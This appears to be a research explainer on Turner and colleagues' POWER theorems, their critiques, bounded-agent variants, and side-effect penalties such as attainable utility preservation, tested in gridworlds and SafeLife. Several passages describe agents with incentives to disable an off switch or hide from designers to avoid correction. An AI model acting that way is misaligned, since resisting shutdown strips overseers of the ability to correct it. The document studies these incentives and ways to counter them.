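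Suppose the three careers have independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and γ approaches 1. All three careers are available from trade school, so its POWER is the average of the best of three draws, 3/4. Only two are available from college, so its POWER is 2/3. Going to trade school therefore seeks more POWER. But each career is equally likely to be the best, and trade school is the optimal first step only if the third career is best, which has probability 1/3. In the other 2/3 of cases, the best career requires college, and trade school would only delay it.

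In Appendix B of the final paper, Turner and colleagues use the same four numbers in an abstract form to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

The two measures disagree because POWER is a mean, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on which action is best for each goal, much as a median does. For the third of goals that favour the trade career, that career's reward averages 3/4 and the better of the other two averages 1/2, so going to trade school instead of straight to college gains an average of 1/4 per step. For the remaining goals, it loses a vanishingly small amount per step. The mean gain over all goals is therefore 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. For the median goal, however, going straight to college is slightly better.

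An agent that has to pick its starting state before learning its goal should pick the one with the most POWER. An early version of the paper imagines such an agent being "airdropped" into the world with a random reward function. An agent that starts from a fixed state and already knows its goal will often do better to pursue that goal directly than to seek POWER first.

The example also depends on treating every delay as a loss, however small. Under the average-reward criterion, going to trade school first is optimal for all three careers, since the years spent there don't affect the long-run average.

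### A theorem that was partly circular

Turner wrote the college story to correct a misreading of an early version of the paper. The last theorem in that version related the probability that a set of paths is optimal to the POWER that those paths contribute at the starting state. If paths through one neighbouring state contribute 100 times as much POWER as paths through another, then with uniform rewards the first set is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. This seems to prove that agents tend to move towards states that give them more power.

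A path's contribution, however, includes only the goals for which the path is optimal. It equals the average reward per step under those goals multiplied by the probability of drawing one of them. In the college example, the paths through college contribute 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 to the starting state's POWER, and the path to the trade career contributes 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. College contributes twice as much, even though trade school has more POWER. The theorem is true, but computing the contributions requires already knowing the probabilities that the theorem is supposed to predict.

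Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out the problem in December 2019. TurnTrout then conceded that the relationship was "a bit tautological" and softened the language of the original announcement. No proof turned out to be wrong, but the example ruled out any theorem that agents always seek the future states with the most resources or power. The 2021 theorems avoid the circularity because one can check for a copy in the map of states and transitions, without working out which policies are optimal.

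### Which environments qualify

The next dispute was about how many maps contain such copies. On the forum where Turner discussed the paper, a critic who had spent more than 40 hours on it complained that it never simply describes the environments its theorems cover. The critic counted about 19 definitions that a reader has to absorb to work this out. The critic also thought that the theorems cover few environments, and gave several kinds of counterexample.

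Chance is the most serious obstacle. If one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, a player who survives the next step can't be certain of reaching any particular ending, because the ghost's position is part of the state. But a player who dies immediately reaches one ending with certainty. No relabelling can turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the survivor's options contain no copy of the immediate death, and the theorems don't apply.

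The three-ending game shows what can go wrong without a copy. Suppose a player who goes right can only pick a fruit to aim for, and gets that fruit with a probability of 60% and the other with 40%. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, four of the six arrangements still favour survival. If they are 10, 9 and 0, four of the six favour death. For example, when the ghost is worth 9 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, going right is worth at most 6 on average. One such orbit is enough to make the "most" claim false.

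Loops can also prevent a copy, because an agent in a loop divides its time among several states. If the weaker action leads to a loop of a length that the stronger action doesn't offer, the theorems again don't apply. Their conclusion may still hold, because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose one action lets the agent settle in either of two states, and the other puts it in a loop between two different states. The loop earns the average of its two rewards, so it can win only if it includes the highest of the four. If no two rewards are equal, the loop includes the highest in half of the arrangements, and settling wins in at least the other half.

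The theorem doesn't cover reversible actions because the options they leave open overlap. If a robot can step left and then come back, it keeps every option it would have had by stepping right, so the theorem can't treat the two sets of endings as alternatives. The critic gave a related example in which the agent moves like a car on a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which stands for shutdown. At each of the first four, the agent can stay or drive on. The numbers below are for independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1.

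| Stop | POWER | Share of goals for which driving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Third | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fifth (off) | 1/2 | none, the road ends |

The critic is right that driving on is optimal for most goals at each of the first three stops, even though it always lowers the agent's POWER. Turner replied that the theorem on behaviour doesn't cover this choice, since the endings available after staying include those available after driving on. Corollary 6.14 does cover the street as a whole, and Turner is right about where the agent ends up, since driving all the way from the first stop to shutdown is optimal for only one goal in five.

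Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer explanation and gave a rule for patient agents. One action tends to be optimal and to seek POWER, compared with another, if two requirements are met. First, the endings it leaves open must contain a copy of the endings the other action leaves open. Second, the two sets of endings must not overlap. Turner had focused on survival because it automatically meets the second requirement, since a dead agent can't do anything it could do while alive. But the first requirement must still be met, and the random ghost violates it.

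They also disagreed about the paper's vase example. The paper suggests that a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase in its way, since breaking it only removes options. The critic pointed out that swapping the rewards for "vase whole" and "vase broken" turns every goal that favours a whole vase into one that favours a broken vase. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, since a robot that spares it can still break it later. If the robot's only choice is between leaving the vase whole and breaking it, goals are split evenly between the two. An even split satisfies the formal definition of "most", but it gives no reason to expect the robot to spare the vase.

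Turner's broader defence was that the theorems had been useful in practice for nearly every environment Turner thought of, apart from known gaps such as worlds the agent can't fully observe. The examples included Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and, more loosely, SafeLife, a game for testing whether agents cause side effects. Another reader thought the condition on long-run behaviour was intuitive and covered many of the real situations that worry people. Neither side counted how many environments qualify, and the examples with chance and loops suggest that a world outside the conditions needs its own calculation.

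The critic also had an objection that applies even to worlds that qualify. Adding a log of all past actions to the description of every state doesn't change what the agent can do, but it turns the map into a tree that branches the same way everywhere. If every state then draws its reward independently from the same distribution, all states have equal POWER. This includes the off state, provided the log keeps recording the commands that a switched-off robot ignores. A goal in this world can reward one exact history and not another that leads to the same situation. Few people would give an agent such a goal, but to exclude these goals a researcher has to judge which goals are plausible, and counting over orbits was meant to avoid that judgement.

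## The lottery ticket: options the agent cannot find

Measures that assume optimal policies count options that nobody would ever find. One policy open to someone walking into a shop is to buy the winning lottery ticket. POWER averages the best achievable results across goals, so this person scores close to the maximum on a goal that only the jackpot would satisfy. Turner and colleagues concede in an appendix that it "seems wrong" to say their reader has the power to win the lottery.

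A customer's POWER in a lottery depends on whether the winner is already fixed at the time of purchase. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 scratch cards, one of which wins, and lets customers pick any card. Some policy picks the winning card for certain, so a patient customer whose only goal is to win has a POWER of 1. Now suppose the shop instead sells 1,000 numbered tickets, and a machine draws the winner at random that evening. The draw enters the model as a transition probability, so the same customer's POWER is 1/1,000. The customer's real chance of winning is 1/1,000 in both cases. The POWER values differ because the definition lets an optimal policy use facts that the customer doesn't know, such as which card wins, but even an optimal policy can't beat a random draw.

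In another of Turner's examples, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some sequence of twitches the person could make that would incapacitate any soldier who saw it. If so, nearly every optimal policy starts with those twitches, and the person has a high average optimal value despite being about to die.

### Two actions out of 10^(10^10)

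Turner and colleagues make the problem precise by describing a world with a start, a left branch, a right branch and five endings where the agent stays forever. In every state the agent has 10^(10^10) actions (a 1 followed by ten billion zeros). At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left branch, half lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. On the right branch, one action leads to ending 3, one leads to ending 4, and all the others lead to ending 5.

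Each state's reward is again an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. An optimal agent gets the better of two draws on the left branch, which averages 2/3, and the best of three on the right, which averages 3/4. The right branch also comes out ahead under Proposition 6.6, because its three endings contain a copy of the two on the left.

Now take an agent that starts without a map and learns by trying random actions in a simulator. It soon finds both branches and endings 1, 2 and 5, but it has no realistic chance of finding endings 3 and 4. A program that had tried a billion billion actions every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36. On the right branch, this agent can only get ending 5, which is worth 1/2 on average.

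| Position | Optimal agent | Agent that cannot find endings 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right branch | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The ranking and the predicted behaviour both reverse. A patient optimal agent goes right for three goals in five, because three of the five endings are on the right. The agent that knows only endings 1, 2 and 5 goes right for one goal in three.

Other measures that use the best available strategy have the same problem. Tarsney considers one that doesn't involve rewards. It is the average, over every possible set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give to that set. In this world, the measure is 3/4 on the left branch and 7/8 on the right, but the right branch falls to 1/2 without the two rare actions.

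### Suboptimal POWER

Turner and colleagues' remedy is to replace the optimal policies with the agent's own. They introduce a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is then

POWER^pol(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) · V_R^{pol(R, γ)}(s′, γ)]

R is a goal drawn from the chosen distribution, and s′ is the state the agent reaches from s after one step of the policy that pol returns for R. V is the value of following that policy from s′. At γ = 1, the expression means its limit as γ approaches 1. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the expression equals ordinary POWER.

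They compare three agents at the start of the world with five endings, with γ = 1.

| Agent | What pol returns | Suboptimal POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | The same random policy for every goal | 1/2 |
| Partly informed | The way to the best of endings 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 |
| Optimal | The way to the best of all five endings | 5/6 |

The uninformed agent would score 1/2 with any number of endings, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its goal and so it gets only the average reward of wherever it ends up. Options raise suboptimal POWER only if the agent would use them differently for different goals.

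For the partly informed agent, going left seeks more suboptimal POWER, even though going right seeks more POWER, which assumes optimal policies. Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power by moving to a better state or by improving pol, the function that assigns it a policy for each reward function.

But their definition covers only the first of these as an action. Whether an action seeks power depends on how the next states compare under one fixed pol. Suppose the uninformed agent spends an hour in the simulator and becomes the partly informed one. Its score rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but we can see this only by computing the measure twice, with two different versions of pol, so the decision to spend that hour doesn't count as seeking power.

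Turner had earlier proposed averaging the return of a fixed algorithm. The algorithm A receives a map of the world M and a reward function R, and returns a policy. Its average return from a state s is

∫ V_R^{A(M, R)}(s, γ) dF(R)

where F is the distribution of goals. Since A has the map, it can fail only by not working out what to do with it. In another variant, the algorithm receives a history of observations in place of the map, and the measure is how well this algorithm could achieve many goals, given what it has seen so far. This variant does register learning. The hour in the simulator becomes part of the history, and the same algorithm returns better policies afterwards. It also gives a sensible answer about the person facing the soldiers, who has little power because no human way of thinking would arrive at the twitches.

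### Digits of pi

The lottery makes POWER too high, but assuming optimality can also hide a reason to seek power, as Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Turner. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible takes over the world's computers. But an optimal policy writes down the correct digits without having to calculate them, so it has no use for computers.

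The same goes for anything else that helps an agent work out what to do. An optimal policy already reflects all the knowledge, search and calculation that could improve it, so an agent gains no POWER from a textbook, a faster processor or a week to think. Bostrom's original list of things that most agents would want included better reasoning, but a theory that assumes perfect reasoning can't be used to test whether agents will seek to reason better.

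Turner agreed that assuming optimality causes the lottery problem, but said it only partly explains the pi problem. Turner thought the pi problem also arises because the models cannot represent an agent thinking about its own thinking, for example "If I got more computers, I'd have more abilities". Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency, since a real agent is part of the world it reasons about.

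A modeller can make computers matter by including them in the state. For instance, the state could record how many machines the agent owns, and those machines could limit how many digits the agent can write per step. Buying a machine then leads to a state with more options and higher POWER. But the modeller must know in advance what each machine will do for the agent, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

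### A door with an unknown code

Most hidden options are easier to find than one action in 10^(10^10). Suppose a robot stands at a vault door that opens with one of 10,000 four-digit codes. It can enter one code per step, and its only goal is to be in the vault, where it gets a reward of 1 per step. The table gives its POWER at the door, or its suboptimal POWER if it doesn't know the code.

| Robot | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9999 |
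|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Tries every code in turn | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Tries codes, but the lock jams for good after three mistakes | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

If the robot can keep trying, its ignorance only delays it, and the delay stops mattering as γ approaches 1, so the optimal value is a fair estimate of what the robot can do. If the lock jams, the robot can't try again, and the optimal value may overstate what it can do. This is a difficulty for the theory because POWER is most informative about irreversible choices, where an agent may not get a second try.

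The code is an example of hidden information. In an MDP, the code is part of the state, so one available policy is "enter the correct code". A real robot sees only the keypad. Researchers model this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state and chooses its actions based on what it has observed so far.

A partially observable problem has two different best policies, one for an agent that sees the whole state and one for an agent that sees only the observations. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains a "student" that sees only observations, with help from a "teacher" that sees everything. It calls only the student's best policy "optimal", because the teacher's is "generally unattainable for the student". Turner and colleagues define POWER using the best policy for an agent that sees the whole state. They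 note that most real-world tasks are partially observable and leave the extension to those tasks for future work.

One standard way to handle hidden information is to make the agent's beliefs part of the state. At first the robot gives each code a probability of 1/10,000. If the lock jams after three mistakes, even the best policy based on these beliefs gives the robot only a 3/10,000 chance of getting in. If someone then slides a note with the code under the door, the robot enters a state where it is certain of the code, and its POWER rises to 1. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes empowerment this way, for each combination of an agent's location and its beliefs about where food is hidden.

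Adding beliefs to the measure lets POWER reflect unexpected discoveries, but POWER barely changes when the agent learns something it could have planned to learn. Suppose the note is on a table one step away and the robot knows it is there. The best policy is to read the note and then enter the code, so the robot's POWER is already γ before it reads the note and 1 afterwards. With γ = 0.9999, reading the note adds only 0.0001.

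Beliefs also can't represent a failure to calculate. Suppose a second lock opens with the larger of the two prime factors of a very long number printed on the door. The printed number determines the code, so an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs gives that code a probability of 1, however long a real computer would need to find it.

We also can't measure an agent's power by how much it knows. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) constructs a case in which an agent sees a hidden variable perfectly but has zero empowerment because its actions have no effect. In the opposite case, the agent learns nothing about the hidden variable but has full control over something unrelated to it.

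*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment is the control an agent could have in principle, given how the world really works. Subjective empowerment is the control it believes it has. True empowerment is the control it can actually exercise. A robot at the vault door that is sure of the wrong code has high objective and subjective empowerment, but almost no true empowerment. The paper gives no operational definition of true empowerment and works with the other two.

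### What would the agent do with another goal?

Suboptimal POWER is an attempt to define that third kind, but pol is hard to specify because we need to know what the agent would do for every goal in the distribution, including goals it has never had. A network trained to play one Atari game has no input for a goal, so without retraining it would behave the same way whatever goal we assigned it. With independent uniform rewards, it would then score 1/2, like the random agent. With unlimited retraining on each new goal, it might approach the optimal score. Its suboptimal POWER could therefore be almost anything between those two scores, depending on how much retraining we allow.

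Turner answered that treating an agent as a function from goals to policies is a useful abstraction even when it isn't literally true. Turner had no clean answer to the question of which plans a person could find, but suggested limiting how much history the algorithm receives or stopping its search after a set time.

For people, researchers can at least propose a model of how they choose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot meant to increase human power. In its model, a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses with some error, but is more likely to pick actions that better serve the goal. A rationality parameter β sets how reliable these choices are. To measure the person's power, the robot raises the probability of reaching each goal to an exponent ζ, adds up the results and takes the base-2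 logarithm.

With this measure, extra options can make a person less powerful. Suppose each option on a menu achieves a different goal and the person has no habits. The table uses ζ = 2 and β = 3. This value of β makes the person about 20 times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one.

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | This person's power | Power of someone who never errs |
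|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

This person's power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 in this example. An optimal agent's POWER would keep rising with every option added. But the peak arises partly because Heitzig and Potham square the probabilities to favour reliable choices over uncertain ones. If we added up the probabilities without squaring them, this person's power would also keep rising, though more and more slowly.

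Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small simulated grid, part of which was behind a locked door that the simulated person could not open. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This doesn't show that modelling human limits made the difference. The person had no action that opened the door, so unlocking it would have raised even an optimal person's power. The two kinds of measure disagree when a person could open the door but doesn't know the code. A robot that maximised the person's optimal POWER would have no reason to tell them the code, whereas Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to provide useful information and teach skills. They also let β vary between states, so the robot has a reason to bring about states in which people choose better.

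All of this depends on the model of the person. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model and the robot then raises a person's power in the model but not in reality. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that results computed from such a model apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. They suggest adding records of real interactions, to compare how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would achieve them by chance. These records replace some of the guesswork with evidence, but only for goals that people have pursued.

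The same trade-off arises when researchers measure AI agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the effects of actions in text-based games from a sample of agents' play. An action that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the estimate, so a winning ticket that no agent bought doesn't count. However, the estimate also misses actions the agents could have taken but happened not to.

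Another approach describes an agent by how far it falls short of the best possible performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by its failure rate δ relative to an optimal agent and by a maximum goal depth, roughly the number of sub-goals a goal combines. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the definition to agents that can't see the whole state. Such an agent may be able to achieve a goal without knowing that it can.

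This idea gives a test of whether a ranking based on optimal policies is safe to use. Suppose an agent always earns at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible result. It then averages at least (1 − δ) × 3/4 on the right branch of the world with five endings, and at most 2/3 on the left. The right branch is guaranteed to have the higher average only if δ is below 1/9. The agent that can't find endings 3 and 4 fails this test badly, because it earns nothing on the right branch when its goal rewards only one of them.

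### Which theorems survive

The proofs about "most" goals depend on swapping rewards between endings. This works for an optimal agent, which follows a reward to its new ending. The partly informed agent can't follow a reward that moves from ending 1 to ending 3.

A goal that rewards a single state has an orbit of eight members, because the world has eight states. For an optimal agent, the right branch has more POWER for three of these goals, the left branch has more for two, and the other three are ties. For the partly informed agent, the left branch still has more POWER for two, but the right branch has more only for the goal that rewards ending 5. The claim that most goals favour the right branch is therefore false for this agent.

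The swap argument still works if the agent has a fixed list of known options and picks the best one for every goal. We then look for copies within the list instead of on the whole map. In this example, the list has two endings on the left and one on the right, and the argument correctly favours the left branch. However, using the argument this way requires knowing what is on the list, and for most trained systems the list would depend on the goal, since a system explores more where it has found rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents by placing a different condition on how agents choose.

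Some predictions drawn from optimal policies also hold for agents that are far from optimal. One critic objected that an optimal policy for the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that studying such policies tells us little about intelligent agents. Turner agreed that some inferences from optimal policies are absurd. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, we still shouldn't predict that intelligent agents would become gods. But for a typical goal, even people can think of a better plan than being switched off, so a more capable agent should be able to as well.

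If being switched off is a single ending, it has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach only two other endings, and picks the better one, averages 2/3. That comparison holds even if the agent knows almost nothing about the remaining endings. To resist shutdown, though, it also has to find an action that prevents it. On AXRP, Turner said that an agent won't seek power if it doesn't know how to bring about the outcomes that would give it power. If only one action in 10^(10^10) disables the off switch, an agent that has to search for it at random will almost certainly be switched off, even if staying on would be better for nearly all of its possible goals.

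## Penalising changes in attainable utility: gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner first used attainable utility to restrain agents rather than to predict their behaviour. A designer who rewards a factory robot for delivering parts may forget to penalise it for spilling paint or breaking machines. Correcting the reward function afterwards doesn't repair a broken machine. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a way to limit such damage without listing everything the robot should leave alone. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one the designer should have specified.

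### The penalty, step by step

The designer supplies a main reward function R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which serve only to measure changes in the agent's abilities. The agent also needs an action that does nothing, called the no-op and written ∅. For each auxiliary goal, Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of action a in state s, meaning the most reward the agent could earn for that goal if it took a now and acted optimally afterwards. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values from where doing nothing would leave them:

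Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten, though nothing about the world would have changed. To remove this effect, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale term. If all auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The agent then learns from the adjusted reward

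R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ is zero or more. Loosely speaking, it expresses how badly the designer thinks R might be wrong.

Suppose the robot is at the Dock, the workshop door sticks, and γ = 0.9. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step at the Dock, the other gives 1 for each step in the Workshop, and the no-op is to stay put. The scale is 10 + 7.36 = 17.36.

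| Action at the Dock | Q, Dock goal | Q, Workshop goal | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (no-op) | 10 | 7.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the door | 9.55 | 8.18 | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 16.36 | 0.94 |

With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty takes away about 0.05 of the robot's main reward each time it tries the door, and 0.63 if it switches itself off. The penalty for trying the door is small because the robot can always walk back out.

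### Why gains cost as much as losses

Trying the door lowers the robot's attainable utility for the Dock goal by 0.45 and raises it for the Workshop goal by 0.82, and AUP penalises both changes. Penalising the increase seems odd, since nobody minds a robot getting better at what people want.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable utility as well as losses because an agent could gain by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designer is about to switch the agent off to correct its reward function. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be off and able to achieve almost nothing. Hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty. If gains count too, hiding incurs a large penalty. The agent also incurs a large penalty for switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, as the table shows.

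A later result makes the danger of rewarding gains more precise. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that doesn't know its true goal until a designer announces it at some later time t. They prove that the best policy for the waiting period maximises the sum of two terms. One is the average reward, over all the goals the designer might announce, that the agent collects while it waits. The other is the expected value of

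γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t, γ)

where s_t is the state the agent is in when it learns its goal. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, all states are equally good on average while the agent waits, so the agent should simply maximise the POWER term.

They also rewrite this solution as a reward function that resembles AUP and includes a comparison to what would have happened under inaction. But it has no absolute value, so the agent earns a bonus whenever its abilities grow. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might then prevent them from correcting it. AUP's absolute value is meant to address this case, but their model can't represent it because the announcement comes at a random time the agent can't influence.

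Penalising gains in attainable utility can also stop an agent from making changes that people want, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A designer worried only about the off switch could protect it directly instead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a separate reward that is 1 while the off switch works and 0 otherwise, and ranks the ordinary task below it. This requires the designer to know in advance that the off switch matters, whereas AUP is supposed to work without a list of what to protect.

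### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. In four of them the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth, Offset, it earns 1 for rescuing a vase. An agent that causes the side effect loses 2 points on a score that it never observes.

| World | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
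| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode |
| Offset | Rescuing the vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1, so these goals contained no information about crates, people or vases. The agent then learned the Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000.

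They compared AUP with an ordinary learner that had no penalty, an earlier method called relative reachability, and versions of AUP that each changed one design choice. All the agents except the ordinary learner and "model-free" AUP used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
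| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The ordinary learner passes Offset and Interference because those worlds test for harm caused by a badly designed penalty. An agent penalised for every departure from the starting state is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, so it blocks the pallet to stop it moving. In Offset, the vase would have fallen off the belt if the agent had never acted. An agent penalised for differing from that outcome is penalised for as long as the vase is intact, so it collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts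 it back on the belt. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline.

Model-free AUP fails in Correction because it assumes optimal policies. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch then has a value of 250 for this goal, and being off has a value of 0. But if the agent does nothing at the first step, an optimal policy for the auxiliary goal would disable the switch at the second, so the attainable utility of doing nothing is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, not 250. Doing nothing appears to preserve the agent's ability to stay on only because Q-values assume that the agent will disable the switch one step later.

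The planning version fixes this by simulating several more steps of inaction after each action before comparing the Q-values. By then, the agent is still working in one branch and switched off in the other. With this version, the agent passes Correction by letting itself be switched off before it reaches the goal, which is the best available outcome in that world. However, the fix requires a model of the world, which the learner in the other version didn't have.

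The results also depended on λ. In Options, a small λ made the penalty too weak to prevent the side effect. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished an episode by reaching the goal in any world. The auxiliary goals have no value once the episode ends, so the penalty for finishing equals the whole scale term, and the adjusted reward for success is 1 − λ. Model-free AUP left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, where it also failed to finish the task.

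With a low discount rate γ, the Q-values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that the agent incurred a large penalty just for moving. Performance in Options was best at about γ = 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that happened to protect the crate. The way they drew the goals probably helped. They gave every state an independent reward, so permanently losing access to many states lowers the attainable utility of almost any goal, because the best of fewer random rewards tends to be lower. Goals that depend on only a few features of the world might be less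 sensitive. Their tests cover only five tiny worlds with one side effect each, and Turner's thesis presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

### Relative reachability and future tasks

AUP grew out of relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues had proposed the year before. Their measure has no auxiliary goals, only states the agent may want to get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

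R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline. Older methods asked only whether the agent could get back to where it started, so once an agent had broken one vase, a hundred more cost nothing extra. Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage.

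Reaching a given state, with a reward of 1, can serve as an auxiliary goal, so relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either measure avoided the bad behaviour in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. In an off-switch test with the never-acted baseline, agents using either measure disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but left it alone when penalised for gains as well. These design choices mattered more in the tests than the choice of measure. However, AUP needs fewer values, because it requires a set for each auxiliary goal, while relative reachability requires one for every pair of states.

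Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase today, for example, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore give the agent a bonus based on the optimal value of a random future task, such as reaching a particular state. On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take food from someone who is eating, since a future task might involve the food.

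The future-task method compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs n′, the bonus is the discount factor γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The agent therefore can't increase the bonus by making a task easier than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

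Krakovna and colleagues chose to compare with the start because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with the start gives it a reason to undo the damage. In Offset, the same incentive made an agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, because the baseline by itself encourages agents to undo the effects people wanted as well as those they didn't.

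All these methods also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so comparing its actions with that outcome gives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

A different objection is that AUP, relative reachability and future tasks count only what the acting agent could do later. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for the rest of its shift. This doesn't reduce the agent's own abilities, but nobody else can use the tool. They propose adding the expected future rewards of others to the agent's own reward, which requires some idea of what the others want.

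### One random goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around, creates and destroys cells, and earns points for a task. The levels contain fragile green patterns that the task reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

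An agent could not realistically learn random rewards assigned separately to billions of states. Instead, the researchers had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on what it saw. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the input. This one compressed the whole screen into a single number, which the researchers used as the only auxiliary reward without choosing what it would represent.

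A second network then learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty was the average change in Q-values, without a scale term.

The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty. AUP used the same algorithm with the adjusted reward.

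| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in marked areas | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
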